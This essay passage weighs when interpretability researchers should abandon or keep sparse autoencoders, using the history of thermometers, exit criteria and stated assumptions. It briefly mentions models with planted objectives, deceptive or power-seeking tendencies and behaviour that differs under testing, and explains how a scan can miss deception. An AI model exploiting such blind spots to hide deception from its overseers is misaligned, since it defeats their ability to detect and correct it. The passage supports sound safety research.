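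A baseline only helps if somebody has tried hard to make it strong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found several advantages for SAE probes, such as spotting accidental patterns in data, but simple methods then gave similar results. Their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how they were "initially tricked" several times in this way, and they had wanted SAEs to win. It would therefore be better if a tool's critics tuned the baselines.

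The threshold of one win in ten is lenient. If the tool and the baseline were equally good, each would win about half the tasks, and the chance that the tool won at most one is

(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1%

So a tool that fails is almost certainly worse than the baseline on tasks like these. Its supporters chose the tasks, so they can't complain that others picked the wrong ones. But they may have chosen only tasks with known answers, where a linear probe is also easy to train.

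#### Predictions from repairs

SAEs do best on this criterion because of the artificial-data test of unstable latents and Matryoshka SAEs. Smith and colleagues praise Matryoshka SAEs in the same post in which they cut back their SAE research, and they recommend this kind of project to others. They also admit that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix.

This criterion helps decide whether a tool deserves more research, while separation, agreement and recovery help decide whether to trust its readings now. A tool can fail those three tests and still be worth improving, and by these standards SAEs were roughly in that position in 2026. A funder could reasonably pay for better SAEs while a company refused to rely on the existing ones.

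Researchers also need a set date for review, because a team that promises to give up a method after three failed repairs can keep using it forever if it never finishes the third. The team could instead agree to review the evidence every year and count an unfinished repair as a failure.

### Does a better tool have to exist first?

It can make sense to give up an instrument before finding a better one, because people may be safer with no instrument than with a bad one. Lakatos held that scientists shouldn't reject a theory until they have a better one, which suited Newton's laws but makes less sense for instruments. A pilot who knows that the altimeter sticks will climb well above mountains that she might have hit if she had trusted it.

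Regnault had an alternative to mercury thermometers, which failed his test, because air thermometers passed it. Chang's account raises the question of what Regnault could have done if no type had passed. Interpretability researchers are closer to that position, because parameter decomposition, like SAEs, gives different results with different seeds. They could still report a range instead of a single reading. A team could train five SAEs, report only the features that appear in at least four of them, and state what share of the activity those features leave out.

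The choice is harder when two types of tool disagree even though tools of each type agree with one another. Regnault found a mild case of this when a thermometer filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 degrees. Comparability can't decide such cases, so researchers need evidence from outside the instruments. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, provided some of it for temperature by defining a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. Interpretability researchers could get such evidence from interventions. If two descriptions of a model predict different effects from a change to its activations, researchers can make the change and check the predictions.

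Imperfect instruments of different types can also support one another. Granados Mateo recounts how Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical one and several filled with alcohol. None was trustworthy at such low temperatures, but they converged on about −40°C. Agreement between an SAE, a probe and a decomposition of the weights would be stronger evidence than agreement among three SAEs, but weaker than it seems if all the tools were designed to find straight directions, as most are.

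### Keeping a tool for some jobs

Regnault kept using mercury thermometers. He used one inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of a small amount of air in a thin tube. Mercury and air thermometers agreed well at the moderate temperatures there, and an error in the temperature of so little air would hardly have affected the result.

Researchers could likewise give up SAEs for some uses and keep them for others. They should use linear probes to detect known concepts, because probes take less compute and are more accurate. The evidence supports keeping SAEs for suggesting hypotheses. DeepMind's team used one to find the question marks in its data, and SAEs helped auditors find a planted objective. But Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in data by other means, so SAEs may not be necessary even for this use.

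A tool for suggesting hypotheses can be useful even if it is often wrong. If nine out of ten surprising latents yield nothing, the researcher has wasted some time, but the tenth may reveal something nobody would have looked for. A linear probe can't make that kind of discovery, because somebody has to choose the concept and collect labelled examples first.

Nobody should use SAEs to certify that something is absent. A company that finds no latent for deception can't conclude that its model isn't deceptive, because the SAE may have missed the feature, absorbed it into others or discarded it as error.

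### Leaving too early and leaving too late

These limits matter because some developers hope to base safety decisions on interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei described Anthropic's long-term aim as a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected such scans to become a key part of how developers test their most capable models, and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

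Staying with a bad instrument could then create false confidence, which Barez and colleagues list among the risks of interpretability. With some invented numbers, suppose one model in ten has a hidden dangerous tendency. A company believes its scan detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models. If a model passes, the company calculates the remaining risk as

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

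But if the scan really detects only 30%, the first and second products both become 0.1 × 0.7, and the risk is about 7.6%. The company would think the model is more than six times safer than it is, so it might cancel other tests.

Giving up a method too early also has drawbacks. If companies had stopped funding all work on model internals in 2025, Anthropic could not have found out how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it seems not to recognise a test. Teams would lose their skills and software, and restarting would take time that a company may not have once it faces a dangerous model. In a July 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcaster Rob Wiblin describes a more modest hope, that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could still help if other methods cover what is missed. That seems right, though no one has shown that present tools reach those figures.

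The two errors call for different standards. When a reading would reassure people, the tool's supporters should bear the burden of proof, and a single failed criterion is enough to stop relying on it. When a reading only prompts a closer look, the tool should stay in use until another method finds more problems for the same effort. A company can apply both standards to the same SAE by investigating anything alarming it finds and giving no weight to a lack of alarming findings.

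Giving up a tool is also not evidence that networks lack structure. In DeepMind's test, the linear probe scored nearly perfectly, which shows that the information was in the model even though the SAE probes used it less well.

### Stating the assumptions in every paper

Exit criteria only work if readers know which assumptions a result depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that any interpretability paper that makes a claim about causes should state it openly and follow five rules:

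1. Make clear in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

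The idea comes from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an effect usually have to state the assumptions that would make the claim valid. Economists call these identification assumptions, because the data single out one explanation only if the assumptions hold. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the latents match the network's own features, that these features have no simpler parts, and that the SAE hasn't missed any important features.

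Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score where they should state such an assumption. If amplifying a latent changes a model's answers, the latent's direction affects behaviour. This doesn't show that the network uses that direction as one of its basic units, because amplifying many other directions would also change the answers.

They examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a score as causal support, and three partly did so. In a second sample of 30 papers, they again found no such section. They counted 19 to 26 papers in that sample that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how strictly they resolved disagreements.

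The second sample is weak evidence. Its two judges read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only slightly better than chance about how much the papers disclosed. The first sample is small, and the researchers chose the papers themselves. But the proposal doesn't need precise figures, because a reader of a paper on SAEs should be able to learn what its conclusion assumes whether 60% or 90% of papers currently leave this out.

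Lee and colleagues make a compatible demand of researchers who want to fix models with interpretability. They ask for a component that stays the same across contexts, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. They report that interventions on SAE features often have different effects on similar inputs.

Authors may paste the same paragraph of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from routine ones. That would be easier if authors included numbers. "We assume that our latents are meaningful" is too vague to commit an author to anything. If an author instead writes "we will withdraw this explanation if fewer than 80% of its latents reappear in five new runs", any reader with enough computing power can test the explanation and may prove it wrong.
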